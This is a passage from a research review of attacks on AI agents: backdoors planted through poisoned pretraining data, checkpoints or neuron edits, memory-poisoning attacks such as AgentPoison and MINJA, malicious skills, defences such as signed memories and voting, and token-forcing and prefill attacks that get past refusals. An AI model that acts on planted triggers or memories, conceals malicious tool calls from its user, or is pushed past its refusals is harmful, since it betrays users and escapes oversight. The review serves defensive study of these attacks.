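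A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is about the simplest kind, and an attacker could use it against an agent for little except making the agent fail. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survived the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate test, they found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. They left agent backdoors to future work.

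### Pretraining poison that survives agent training

Hu and colleagues took up that question a year later. They built models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the design of Qwen3, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then fine-tuned each model on clean examples of commands and conversations, trained it to prefer safe answers, and used reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The backdoored behaviour was writing a command that would download and run a program from the attacker's server.

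They compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that never occurs in normal text, so the attacker would have to plant it in something the agent reads. The other was a family of file paths that would occur naturally on a particular company's computers. The attacker would not need to plant those, because a user's own request could contain one.

The headline success rate of about 92% is the share of requests for which the agent wrote the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. The rates per attempt are much lower.

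| Model size | Ordinary path, within 32 attempts | Ordinary path, per attempt | Rare string, within 32 attempts | Rare string, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues justify the higher figure by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This is reasonable for a trigger that comes up every day, but for a user who meets it once, the right figure is 50.9%, which is still bad. As with repeated prompt injections, the successes were concentrated in a few cases. If attempts were independent, the rare string would have worked at least once for about 44% of requests, but it did so for only 10.5%.

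Clean training did not remove the backdoor. With ordinary paths as triggers, the backdoor's success rate within 32 attempts in the 4-billion-parameter model was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Unpoisoned models never wrote the attacker's command, with or without a trigger. Poisoned models wrote it in at most 0.06% of attempts on trigger-free versions of the rare-string tasks, and never on a separate set of ordinary command-line tasks.

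The comparison between triggers is less convincing because the tests used different kinds of requests. The rare-string tests used routine jobs such as listing files, and the researchers removed any that involved downloading or installing. The ordinary-path tests used requests to set up software, and one example asks the agent to use a remote set-up script. Downloading and running a program is close to what the user wanted in these requests, so the backdoor only has to supply the wrong address. The trigger-free checks did not include such requests, so some of the 92.7% may depend on the type of request rather than the file path.

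The attack succeeded more often on larger models in every set-up where it worked at all, and Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable. But results varied widely between training runs. At 1.7 billion parameters, the three runs behind the 51.9% average ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. Three small model sizes are also a weak basis for predicting how a leading model hundreds of times larger would behave. The test checked only whether the agent wrote the command in a single reply, and did not run the command. A second model judged that 98.5% of a sample of the ordinary-path commands would have worked.

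These experiments don't confirm that a fixed number of documents is enough for an agent backdoor. The 0.1% dose came to about 500,000 short documents, 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor that produces gibberish. When Hu and colleagues tried smaller doses, 250 documents didn't work in any run. With 2,500 documents, the highest final success rate was 1.4% within 32 attempts.

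With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare-string trigger, the rate within 32 attempts was 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. These results fit neither the idea that a backdoor needs a fixed number of poisoned documents nor the idea that it needs a fixed share of the training data. However, each figure comes from one training run, and the amount of clean text differed between models. It is unclear why agent backdoors need so many more poisoned documents than backdoors that produce gibberish. Writing a specific command may be harder to learn, or the later training may erase backdoors created with few poisoned documents.

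### Poisoned datasets and checkpoints for coding agents

Attackers can backdoor an agent without getting their text into someone else's pretraining data. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a November post on Microsoft's security blog, describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can make coding agents run an attacker's code. Developers routinely download both datasets and checkpoints from public collections, much as they download software.

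Syros and colleagues, who include three of the post's authors, tested an attack that spreads through a published checkpoint. The attacker fine-tunes an open-weight reasoning model on poisoned data and publishes it with a harmless-sounding description. After that, the attacker has no control over who uses the model or in which agent program. When the trigger appears in a tool result, such as the contents of a file, the model makes a malicious tool call. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to find leftover notes in some code. The agent runs the malicious call alongside the search, and its final reply mentions only the notes. This is close to the thought attack that Yang and colleagues described two years earlier, but the consequences are far more serious.

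Syros and colleagues tested two models, three agent programs and three malicious actions that exposed, altered or destroyed the user's data or system. The best attack succeeded 96.2% of the time. Modern agent programs use similar formats for tool calls, so a backdoor could work across several of them. The attacker could also restrict it to one.

Planting the backdoor made the models worse at programming, though further training recovered most or all of the loss. Syros and colleagues conclude that coding agents take more effort to backdoor than chatbots. They expect that effort to shrink as coding agents get better at building training pipelines.

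An attacker may not need to train the model. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons could turn a capable agent model into a sleeper agent, a model with a dormant backdoor, although advanced agents could detect such edits. In *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Pogorelec (2026) calls the method Lazarus and notes that it requires no retraining. Skipping retraining removes much of the cost of the checkpoint route, but the attacker still has to get someone to use the altered model.

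### How plausible each route is

Publishing a poisoned checkpoint is probably the most practical route, because the attacker controls the whole training process and can test the backdoor before release. The attacker still has to get people to download the model, which is easier if it scores better than the original. This attack threatens people who run modified open-weight models from unknown publishers, but not companies that train their own models from scratch.

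An attacker could also plausibly poison fine-tuning data, because small amounts can work. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, 40 poisoned examples were enough for every triggered request to succeed. The attacker has to get these examples into a dataset that a developer will use. Souly and colleagues note that developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. They add that researchers have studied this possibility less than poisoned web text.

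*Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes a less obvious attack, made through the environment in which an agent practises. Some developers record what an agent does there and train the next version on the recordings. An attacker who controls part of the environment can therefore influence the recordings without touching the dataset. A malicious web page that misleads the current agent could also change how the next version behaves. How often this could happen depends on whether developers let their agents practise on the open web and how carefully they check the recordings.

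Poisoning a leading model's pretraining data is possible in principle, but its feasibility is the hardest to judge of all the routes. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of one typical pretraining dataset. That is more than the 0.1% Hu and colleagues used. But a Wikipedia campaign on that scale would be hard to hide, and developers filter the text they collect and remove duplicates.

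Whether this route is practical depends heavily on an unresolved question: whether the attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed share of the corpus. In a corpus of 12 trillion tokens, a 0.1% share is 12 billion tokens, or about 60 million documents of the length Hu and colleagues used. Few attackers could place that many. If 500,000 documents were enough for a corpus of any size, a well-funded attacker might manage it. Even then, the attacker would get one chance and could not test the result until the developer released the model, perhaps a year later.

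### Evidence of real use

The researchers in these experiments all planted their own backdoors, so their work shows that such attacks are possible, not that criminals are using them. Real attackers have targeted the same supply chain, but with ordinary malware. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) analyses a fake extension that used the name of Anthropic's coding agent. Its "backdoor" was a hidden way to log in to the victim's computer, not something a model had learned. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reports that two malicious releases of a Microsoft toolkit for building agents stole passwords and access keys as soon as Python, the programming language the toolkit uses, started.

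Both incidents show that attackers can get malicious components into the tools agent developers install, and a backdoored model checkpoint could be distributed the same way, but neither is a confirmed case of a trained backdoor in use. They also suggest why criminals might prefer ordinary malware, which starts working immediately on every machine where it is installed, whereas a trained backdoor takes more skill to make and may never be triggered. The main advantage of a trained backdoor is that it contains no malicious code for a virus scanner to find, which would matter most to a patient attacker with a particular target.

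A lack of confirmed cases would not be very reassuring. A backdoor leaves no trace until it is triggered, and then the agent's log records a harmful command that looks much like the result of a prompt injection or a mistake. To confirm a backdoor, investigators would have to identify the trigger and show that a clean version of the model ignores it. Outsiders usually have no clean version to compare if the model's training data is secret.

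## Can an agent be backdoored through its memory or tools, with the model untouched?

An attacker can backdoor an agent without changing the model's weights by planting text in a store the agent consults. The text does nothing until a related request makes the agent fetch it. It then enters the prompt like any other text, and the model may act on it. Replacing the model with a clean copy would not remove the backdoor, because the planted text would still be in the store.

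### How an entry gets from memory into the prompt

An agent's memory soon holds more than fits in a prompt, so the program has to choose which entries the model sees. The usual method is retrieval. An embedding model, a separate neural network, turns each stored entry into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. When a request arrives, the program turns it into a vector too and compares it with the stored ones, usually by cosine similarity:

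similarity(q, k) = (q · k) / (|q| × |k|)

Here q is the vector for the request and k is the vector for an entry. The program copies the few entries with the highest similarity into the prompt. When the store holds documents instead of memories, developers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

Suppose each vector has only two numbers and the program fetches one entry. An attacker has planted an entry recommending an overpriced Lisbon hotel, and the only other entry is a harmless note about formatting reports.

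| Stored entry | Vector | Similarity to a Lisbon hotel request (1, 0) | Similarity to a report request (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted hotel note | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| Harmless report note | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Report requests don't bring the planted note into the prompt, but the first request for a Lisbon hotel does. A genuine hotel note with a similarity of 0.97 would displace it, so an attack through memory also depends on what else is in memory. Chu points out that the planting looks like a normal write and the later use looks like a normal read. No single session contains evidence of both.

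### Write access or ordinary queries

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumed an attacker who can write a few entries directly into the store, for example by editing a Wikipedia page that feeds it. They searched for a trigger phrase that moves any request containing it close to the planted entries in embedding space and away from ordinary requests. The agent then retrieves the attacker's examples when a request contains the phrase, and rarely otherwise. The search used the embedding model's internals, but the phrases often worked with other embedding models too.

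*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that doesn't require write access to the agent's memory. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent that saves past work as examples and shares them among all users. For example, the attacker's questions lead the agent to confuse one patient with another, and the agent saves the faulty reasoning. Over repeated queries, the attacker removes the misleading part of the questions so that the saved records look normal. When someone else asks about the first patient, the program fetches these records and the model may repeat the mistake.

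| | AgentPoison | MINJA |
|---|---|---|
| Access to memory | Direct writing | Ordinary queries |
| Further assumption | Someone puts the trigger phrase in a request | Users share one memory |
| What activates the attack | An unusual phrase | A normal mention of a particular patient, drug, product or term |
| Planted material | 2 to 20 entries in stores of 700 to 23,000 | 10 or 15 attack queries among 30 or 50 harmless ones |
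| Average attack success | 62.6% | 76.8% |

AgentPoison's summary reports a success rate above 80%, but that matches how often every retrieved entry was a planted one (81.2% of tests). The harmful outcome occurred in 62.6% of tests, averaged over driving, question-answering and hospital-records agents running on GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. Even that may be too high, because in one set-up of the hospital agent, Chen and colleagues counted a harmful outcome in 68.9% of tests, although the model chose the attacker's action in only 7.7% of cases after a successful retrieval. The same agent got only 32.8% of its tasks right without any attack, so some of those outcomes were probably its own mistakes. The retrieval result is more reliable, and the rate still averaged 62.0% with a single planted entry.

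In the MINJA tests, 98.2% of attempts to plant a record succeeded. The attack itself succeeded at rates from 57.0% on one hospital dataset to 98.9% for a shopping agent running on GPT-4o. The set-up favoured the attacker, because the memories started with four records or none, and about a quarter of all queries were attacks. Raising the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100 cut success on that hospital dataset from 68.9% to 31.1%. On a second hospital dataset, success fell only from 95.6% to 88.9%, and for the shopping agent it hardly changed. Dong and colleagues suggest that questions in the first dataset are short and alike across patients, so harmless records are often retrieved instead of planted ones. An agent's memory in a working hospital could hold thousands of records, far more than they tested.

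MINJA also fails if each user has a separate memory, unless the attacker gets into the victim's account. Dong and colleagues argue that hijacking an account is still easier than getting write access to the memory store. They are probably right, but someone with the victim's account can do plenty of damage without poisoning memory. Mia and colleagues consider the evidence for jailbreaks through memory limited so far.

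### Planted text in a document the agent reads

A prompt injection can reach an agent's memory if the agent saves what it reads, even when the attacker has no write access or shared storage. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely states that the user wants invoices forwarded to an outside address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice. An agent that saves the instruction as a preference might also forward every later invoice, long after the email has left the prompt.

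The tests used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, with five open-source memory systems. Each run planted one piece of text in a tool result during the first task, then continued with ordinary tasks. The last column of the table shows the results when another model first tuned the planted text to each memory system.

| Memory system | Runs in which the text was stored | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks with the harmful action | The same, with tuned text |
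|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |

The differences come largely from how each system processes text. Mem0 uses a language model to extract facts from a session, and this step sometimes drops the planted instruction. Graphiti stores the full text but returns short facts about relationships, which often leave the instruction out. Neither system was designed this way as a defence. Even when the agent retrieved untuned text, it took the harmful action in only about a quarter of tasks, and in 14% with Mem0.

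A long harmless history weakened the attack. When the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations and the tasks came from several domains, the harmful action appeared in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and in none of them with Letta. But low rates per task add up over a long run, and 45.2% of these runs with Memora included at least one harmful action.

Planted text can also multiply, because an agent that acts on it may save an account of what it did, creating a new entry with the same instruction. Among tasks that retrieved untuned planted text, 18% to 40% retrieved such a copy, depending on the system. Deleting the original entry may not remove the instruction from memory. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite a February 2026 Microsoft report on the manipulation of AI memory for profit, so interest in this route extends beyond researchers.

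### Seven attacks in one framework

The separate studies used different agents and measures, so their success rates are hard to compare. *BackdoorAgent* runs seven published attacks in a common framework that divides an agent's loop into planning, memory and tool use. An attack alters the output of one stage (a plan, some retrieved entries or a tool result), and the framework records how the change affects later steps.

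The seven attacks include AgentPoison, at the memory stage, and BadAgent, at the planning stage, which trains its backdoor into the model. The researchers tried to make a question-answering agent give a chosen wrong answer, a coding agent delete data, a web agent buy the wrong item, and a driving agent stop suddenly.

In *BackdoorAgent*, attacks on agents running GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini succeeded most often on average when they targeted memory (77.97%), followed by tools (60.28%) and planning (43.58%). The paper's summary presents these figures as how often triggers persisted, but the detailed results show that they are attack success rates. The averages leave out the web agent, where the three memory attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded less than 6% of the time on average.

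The averages are weak evidence that memory is the most vulnerable stage. The planning figure comes from a single attack, BadChain, because the researchers ran BadAgent only on open-weight models. The tool figure combines AdvAgent, which succeeded 87.7% of the time, with DemonAgent, which succeeded 32.9% of the time. One weak attack can therefore make a stage look safer. Memory attacks were also the most successful against Claude, Gemini and Qwen models, though by only one point for Qwen. DeepSeek models were more vulnerable to tool attacks.

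Success depended heavily on the model and the task, as the results for AgentPoison show.

| Model | Coding | Question answering | Driving | Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.5% | 28.5% | 39.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.5% | 37.9% | 48.8% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.0% | 48.9% | 92.7% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 78.4% | 57.3% | 95.2% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.4% | 55.8% | 39.5% | Not tested |

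BadChain succeeded in 1.0% of coding tests and 97.4% of web tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Against five open-weight models, it succeeded 12% to 22% of the time in coding and question answering but 92% to 98% in driving. *BackdoorAgent* attributes the higher driving rate to the task's loop, in which each bad action changes the next situation, so errors compound. That can't be the whole explanation, because BadChain succeeded only 14% to 58% of the time against closed models in the same loop.

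### Why a good test score says little about safety

GPT-5 mini had the highest coding score of the closed models without an attack, at 81.8%, but AgentPoison still succeeded against it 78.4% of the time. Attacks also didn't reliably lower the scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 75.8% of coding tasks without an attack and 85.4% under AgentPoison, which succeeded in 86.5% of tests. The task's checks only test whether the code works, so an agent can pass them even if it also took unwanted actions.

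The accuracy figures under attack in *BackdoorAgent* may be unreliable. *BackdoorAgent* reports measuring accuracy and attack success on the same runs. But in one question-answering test, it reports that GPT-5 mini gave the attacker's wrong answer 93.5% of the time and the right answer 57.4% of the time, which is impossible if both figures describe the same answers. Whatever the correct figures are, passing clean tests doesn't rule out a backdoor in memory or tools, because clean tasks lack the trigger, just as they do for a backdoor in the weights.

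A detector designed for backdoored chatbots, which looks for unusual token probabilities, did only modestly better than chance on agents. *BackdoorAgent* suggests that harmless reasoning and tool results dilute the signal over many steps.

### Malicious skills and plugins

Skills and plugins are packages that add instructions, code or both to an agent. A malicious instruction targets the model's judgement, since it works only if the model follows it. In the ClawSafety tests, skill files were the attacker's most successful route. If the program loads a skill only for the job it describes, the skill's instructions can stay inactive until that job comes up, much like a planted memory.

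Malicious code in a package is ordinary malware and does not depend on the model following instructions. The fake Claude Code extension and the poisoned releases of Microsoft's agent toolkit worked this way. *MemoryDojo* cites a larger attack of this kind, reported by the security company Socket in May 2026, in which 34 packages across three public software collections contained a cryptocurrency stealer. A virus scanner may find such code but will probably miss a plausible sentence telling an agent where to send invoices. Training a model to distrust instructions may protect against that sentence but probably not against the code. One package can contain both kinds of attack, so checking for only one is not enough.

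### Comparing memories with one another

*A-MemGuard* (2025) proposes a defence that checks retrieved memories against one another. According to *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), the system works out what the agent would conclude from each memory separately, then removes memories that lead to reasoning outside the consensus. It saves the failures it catches as "lessons" for later tasks. Chu's survey reports that it stops more than 95% of attacks and reduces speed by about 15%.

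The defence did worse in later tests. In *SAFE-Mem* (2026), 13.1% of attacks still got through with GPT-5.6 Terra. On a benchmark with no attacks, the defence cut accuracy from 50.2% to 38.1%, presumably because it discarded unusual but useful memories. It also adds work to every request, and *MEMSAD* (2026) notes that this work grows with the number of entries retrieved. Checking each entry once, before saving it, avoids this extra work on each request.

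The method's main assumption is that most retrieved memories are genuine. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that the method works against a few planted entries but fails when the attacker floods the store with entries that match one another, because these become the consensus. AgentPoison is a hard case for the same reason. In 81.2% of its tests, every retrieved entry was planted, so there was no genuine entry to compare against. With only one entry, there is nothing to compare, and the adapted version in *MemForm* (2026) skips the check.

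### Signing entries and taking a vote

The defence in *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) checks where a memory entry came from. When the agent saves an entry, a trusted server adds a cryptographic signature covering the text, session and time. The program ignores any entry without a valid signature. Against an attacker who writes directly to the database, as in AgentPoison, signing cut attack success from between 93% and 100% to zero. This assumes that the attacker can't obtain the signing key and that every write passes through the trusted server.

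A signature shows that an entry came through the proper route, but the entry can still be false. In MINJA, the agent saves the false record, so the server signs it. With signing alone, attacks by legitimate users still succeeded 93% to 100% of the time in Sharma's tests. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) found a similar success rate, 99% to 100%, for attacks using forged reasoning.

SMSR therefore adds a vote. The program retrieves m entries, draws k of them at random and asks the model for an answer. It repeats this five times, a judge model labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the most common label wins. If t of the retrieved entries are planted, the chance that one draw contains none of them is:

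P(clean draw) = C(m − t, k) / C(m, k)

C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k entries from m. With 20 entries, one of them planted, and five in each draw, a draw has a 75% chance of missing the planted entry. That entry then has a 10.4% chance of appearing in at least three of the five draws, so it can win the vote at most that often. The protection weakens quickly as the attacker plants more entries.

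| Planted entries | Upper limit with 20 retrieved | Measured with 20 retrieved | Measured with 10 harmless entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 8.0% | 37.8% |
| 2 | 40.2% | Not tested | 80.0% |
| 3 | 68.4% | Not tested | 92.7% |

In a more realistic test, where the attacker only sent queries and the agent itself wrote the false entry, the full defence cut the attack's success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%. The defence needs ten model calls per request instead of one, and it lowered accuracy on harmless questions from 90% to 85%.

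The defence's weak point is that it relies on the judge to recognise malicious answers. In a small comparison, the attack succeeded 93.3% of the time when the vote counted identical answers instead of the judge's labels, because honest answers varied in wording while the false claim stayed the same. Sharma's test questions each had a known right answer and a known false one. A company's real judge would often have neither, and if it could reliably spot a false policy, the vote would be mostly unnecessary.

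Sharma also tested a simplified version of A-MemGuard, which let through 3.8% of attacks with one planted entry, compared with 8.0% for SMSR. Sharma calls the two comparable, but the rates correspond to about 17 and 36 successful attacks in 450 trials each, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The simplified version compared an answer based on memory with one from the model's own knowledge, and used the latter when they differed. But the questions were about an invented company's policies, which the model could not know, so the check would probably reject true memories as well. Sharma does not report how often it did.

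Other designs keep more of an entry's history. *MemLineage* (2026) records which memories the agent derived from which others, so a false claim stays linked to its origin when the agent rewrites it. The system must then decide how to treat everything that came from outside. In the *SAFE-Mem* tests, a defence that withheld all of it cut attack success to 2.7% or less, but recall of what users had asked the agent to remember fell to 9.6%, because most of that information had arrived alongside outside content.

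## What is model interrogation, and when does it threaten an agent?

Model interrogation manipulates a model's output as it is generated, while jailbreaks, prompt injections and planted memories work through its input. The attacker asks a forbidden question in plain words. When the model starts to refuse, the attacker makes it output a different token and continue from there. The attacker needs some control over the model's output, which a stranger who writes a web page doesn't have.

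Zhang and colleagues at Purdue University, who introduced the term in December 2023, at first assumed that the attacker could see the model's token scores. In the peer-reviewed version, *On Large Language Models’ Resilience to Coercive Interrogation* (2024), they assumed that the attacker could see only a ranked list of the most likely tokens, without their scores.

### Two observations about refusals

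The method relies on two observations. The first is that when a model refuses, the lower-ranked tokens can still contain a usable answer. Suppose a guest asks the Lisbon hotel's chat assistant, which its developer trained to discuss only bookings, where to buy good custard tarts. The table shows invented probabilities for the first token of the reply.

| Rank | First token | Probability | Likely continuation |
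|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sorry | 90% | An apology and a refusal |
| 2 | I | 7% | A statement that it handles only bookings |
| 3 | Our | 2.5% | A remark about the hotel's breakfast |
| 4 | Try | 0.5% | The name of a bakery |

The assistant can name a bakery but almost never does. If 0.5% of its replies start with "Try" and 80% of those go on to name a bakery, that route produces a recommendation in only 0.4% of all replies. If someone forces the assistant to start with "Try", the figure rises to 80%.

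Second, a model that has begun to answer tends to keep answering. In the Purdue experiments, models wrote about 74 to 90 tokens of harmful content on average after each forced choice.

When the researchers forced only the first token of the answer, the attack's success rate fell by half, so models often went back to refusing partway through. Most forced choices came at the first token, as one would expect if safety training mainly affects the start of an answer. The others came at no particular position, so these models evidently had some resistance beyond the first few tokens.

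### The Purdue experiments

Zhang and colleagues asked seven open-weight and three commercial models 50 harmful questions from a 2023 competition. The attacker gets one answer to each question in the one-round test and five different answers in the five-round test, where only one needs to be successful. An answer counted as successful if it was relevant, complete and clear. The table shows the results for the five general-purpose open-weight models.

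| Model | Success in one round | Success in five rounds | Average number of forced choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B | 44 of 50 | 47 of 50 | 3.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 48 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 2.8 |
| Llama2-7B | 45 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 2.7 |
| Llama2-13B | 46 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 2.9 |
| Llama2-70B | 47 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 2.4 |

The averages are 92% for one round and 98% for five rounds. They cover only these five models, although the paper's introduction gives them right after mentioning all ten. The one-round average over all ten models is about 77%.

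The other two open-weight models were versions of Code Llama, which Meta trained for programming. The instruction-following version gave harmful answers to 28 questions in one round and 43 in five. The version that completes Python code gave a harmful answer to only one question in a single round, mostly because it kept repeating itself. When the researchers discouraged repetition, it gave harmful answers to 30 in one round and 37 in five. Training the models for code had therefore not removed their information about other subjects.

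The three commercial models were older OpenAI models that continue a piece of text. The service returned only the five most likely tokens at each position, and the attack succeeded on 38, 38 and 23 questions.

Zhang and colleagues also interrogated models with 50 ordinary questions and collected ten answers to each, all of them harmless and reasonable. Forcing unlikely tokens does not by itself make a model produce harmful text, so the harm in the main experiment came from the questions.

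The main weakness of the study is that its authors judged the answers themselves, because they had trouble getting ethical approval to show the material to other people. At least two of them read each answer and checked whether it was relevant, complete and clear, but not whether it was correct. Their method assumes that the model knows the true answer. On a technical subject, a forced answer could be clear and detailed but wrong.

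A small test on personal data has the same problem. Llama2-70B produced three authors' correct email addresses and one author's password. The researchers could not tell whether the model had memorised this information or guessed it. Work email addresses often follow a simple pattern, so a correct guess would not be surprising.

All these models date from 2023 or earlier. The results show that attackers could still extract harmful answers from these models after safety training, but not how often they would succeed against current models.

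### Comparison with jailbreaks

Zhang and colleagues compared interrogation with two automated jailbreaks on Llama2-70B. Zou and colleagues' jailbreak uses optimised strings, while GPTFuzzer repeatedly alters human-written prompts until one works.

| Method | One round | Five rounds | Average time to a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrogation | 47 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 229 seconds |
| Optimised strings | 31 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 2,111 seconds |
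| GPTFuzzer | 25 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 1,093 seconds |

The paper's headline comparison is between 92%, the average over five models, and 62%, the result for optimised strings on Llama2-70B alone. On that model, the fair comparison is 94% against 62% for optimised strings, or 50% for GPTFuzzer.

Over five rounds, the gap narrows to 100% against 92%. Interrogation therefore gains little for an attacker who can recognise a good answer and try again, and is more useful to one who can't and has to rely on the first answer.

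The claim that interrogation is 10 to 20 times faster also seems overstated. By the average times in the table, it was about 5 times faster than GPTFuzzer and 9 times faster than optimised strings. For the fastest variant, these figures were about 8 and 15, respectively. The averages exclude failed attempts.

The comparison favoured the jailbreaks in one respect, because the researchers did not mark down jailbreak answers for being unclear. Answers to GPTFuzzer prompts often buried the harmful content in a long invented dialogue, and models often stopped partway through answering optimised strings.

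The methods also need different access, so an attacker often can't choose freely between them. If an agent accepts only typed requests, an attacker could try GPTFuzzer directly, but not interrogation.

### Related attacks on newer models

Some services let a customer write the first words of the model's reply, which the model then continues. Developers use this to get answers in a particular format. It gives an attacker cruder control than interrogation does, because the attacker chooses only the start of the answer.

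In *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (September 2026), Brůna, Bridges and Ek tested it on three reasoning models. They sent each model 100 harmful requests and supplied an opening, a piece of invented reasoning, both or neither. The ranges in the table cover two kinds of opening, one generic and one written for each request.

| Model | Plain request | Reasoning supplied | Opening supplied | Both supplied |
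|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1% | 1% | 78–83% | 97–99% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0% | 0% | 19–56% | 65–76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0–1% |

Supplied reasoning had almost no effect alone but a large effect when combined with a supplied opening for the answer. Brůna and colleagues suggest that a model can still begin its answer with a refusal after a finished piece of reasoning, but has few ways to continue an unfinished sentence. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the evidence that refusal depends heavily on how an answer starts.

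The differences between models matter more than the highest figure. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a partial harmful answer in up to 8% of cases but almost never a full one, so a model can learn to resist supplied openings. Gemini's high rates may be partly due to its service, which leaves safety filtering off by default. DeepSeek V4 Flash was one of the targets and also judged all the answers. It agreed with a human on 92 of 100 sampled answers, but the whole sample came from one condition on one model.

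In *Controlled Decoding Attacks on Black-Box LLMs*, also published in September, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked services that return only text by estimating the hidden token probabilities from repeated samples of the model's output. On Gemini 3.5 Flash, their method had higher average harm scores than four prompt-based jailbreaks on all three sets of requests. On GLM-5, a Chinese model, it scored highest on two sets, but one of the jailbreaks scored higher on the third (4.45 against 3.83). The scores measure how harmful the answers were, so they are not comparable with Zhang and colleagues' success rates.

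Wang and colleagues also found that their attack substantially changed the model's token probabilities at only a few positions in an answer. This is consistent with the Purdue experiments, which forced only a small number of choices on much older models. The attack still needs a service that continues from a supplied opening, and it takes many requests per answer. Hiding token scores therefore makes this kind of attack slower and more expensive but does not prevent it.

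### Who could use it against an agent

All three studies tested only text generation, not tool-calling agents, so their success rates don't show how often interrogation would get an agent to complete a harmful task. The threat to agents must be inferred from who controls the model's output.

| Person | Control over the model's output |
|---|---|
| Author of a web page or email | None |
| User of a finished agent | Usually none |
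| Developer building an agent on a commercial model | Whatever settings the service offers |
| Person running an open-weight model | Complete |
| Intruder on the computer that runs the model | Potentially complete |

Interrogation is useful for getting something the attacker lacks the knowledge or skill to produce, such as a plan or working code. An intruder with complete control would hardly need it to make an agent act, because they could write the tool calls directly. The most plausible attacker is therefore the person who runs the agent, and the victims are other people.

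Even for that person, an agent is harder to interrogate than a chatbot, because it produces a new output at every step and the model may refuse at each one. If each step needed 2.76 forced choices, the average for the Purdue questions, a 40-step task would need about 110. The real number could be much lower, because the agent's earlier compliance stays in the prompt and makes further compliance more likely. Zhang and colleagues warn that forcing too many tokens makes the output worse, and a tool call with even a small formatting error may not run.

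The closest evidence from agents comes from Andriushchenko and colleagues, who found that forcing Claude 3 Haiku to call tools roughly tripled its harm score. Forcing a tool call controls the type of output rather than individual tokens.

An outsider may imitate a little of this control. Brůna and colleagues describe earlier work on ChatInject, an attack that copies the format of a conversation to hide forged model replies inside other text. If an agent mistakes a forged reply for its own earlier output, it may continue in the same way. This is a prompt injection, since the attacker never chooses the model's tokens, but it exploits the same tendency to continue. Anyone who can edit an agent's stored history could do something similar.

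### Limits on token scores and supplied openings

A company that keeps its model's weights secret can decide how much control to give its customers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used token probabilities and score adjustments to copy part of several commercial models. OpenAI and Google tightened their rules in 2024 in response to this copying rather than to interrogation.

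OpenAI still offers some of this control. Its developer reference page, *Create chat completion*, lists one option that returns up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position and another that adjusts token scores strongly enough to ban or force a token. The page warns that the available options depend on the model, particularly for newer reasoning models. On OpenAI's user forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message stating that reasoning models do not support token probabilities. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reports getting token probabilities from both models by turning reasoning off. These are individual users' reports, and OpenAI may have changed the rules since.

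Companies also differ on whether they accept supplied openings. According to Brůna and colleagues, OpenAI's two main interfaces ignore them and DeepSeek's accepts them. Google's own interface for Gemini 3 rejected them. Google also offers an interface compatible with software written for OpenAI, and that one still accepted them, which left a way around the restriction.

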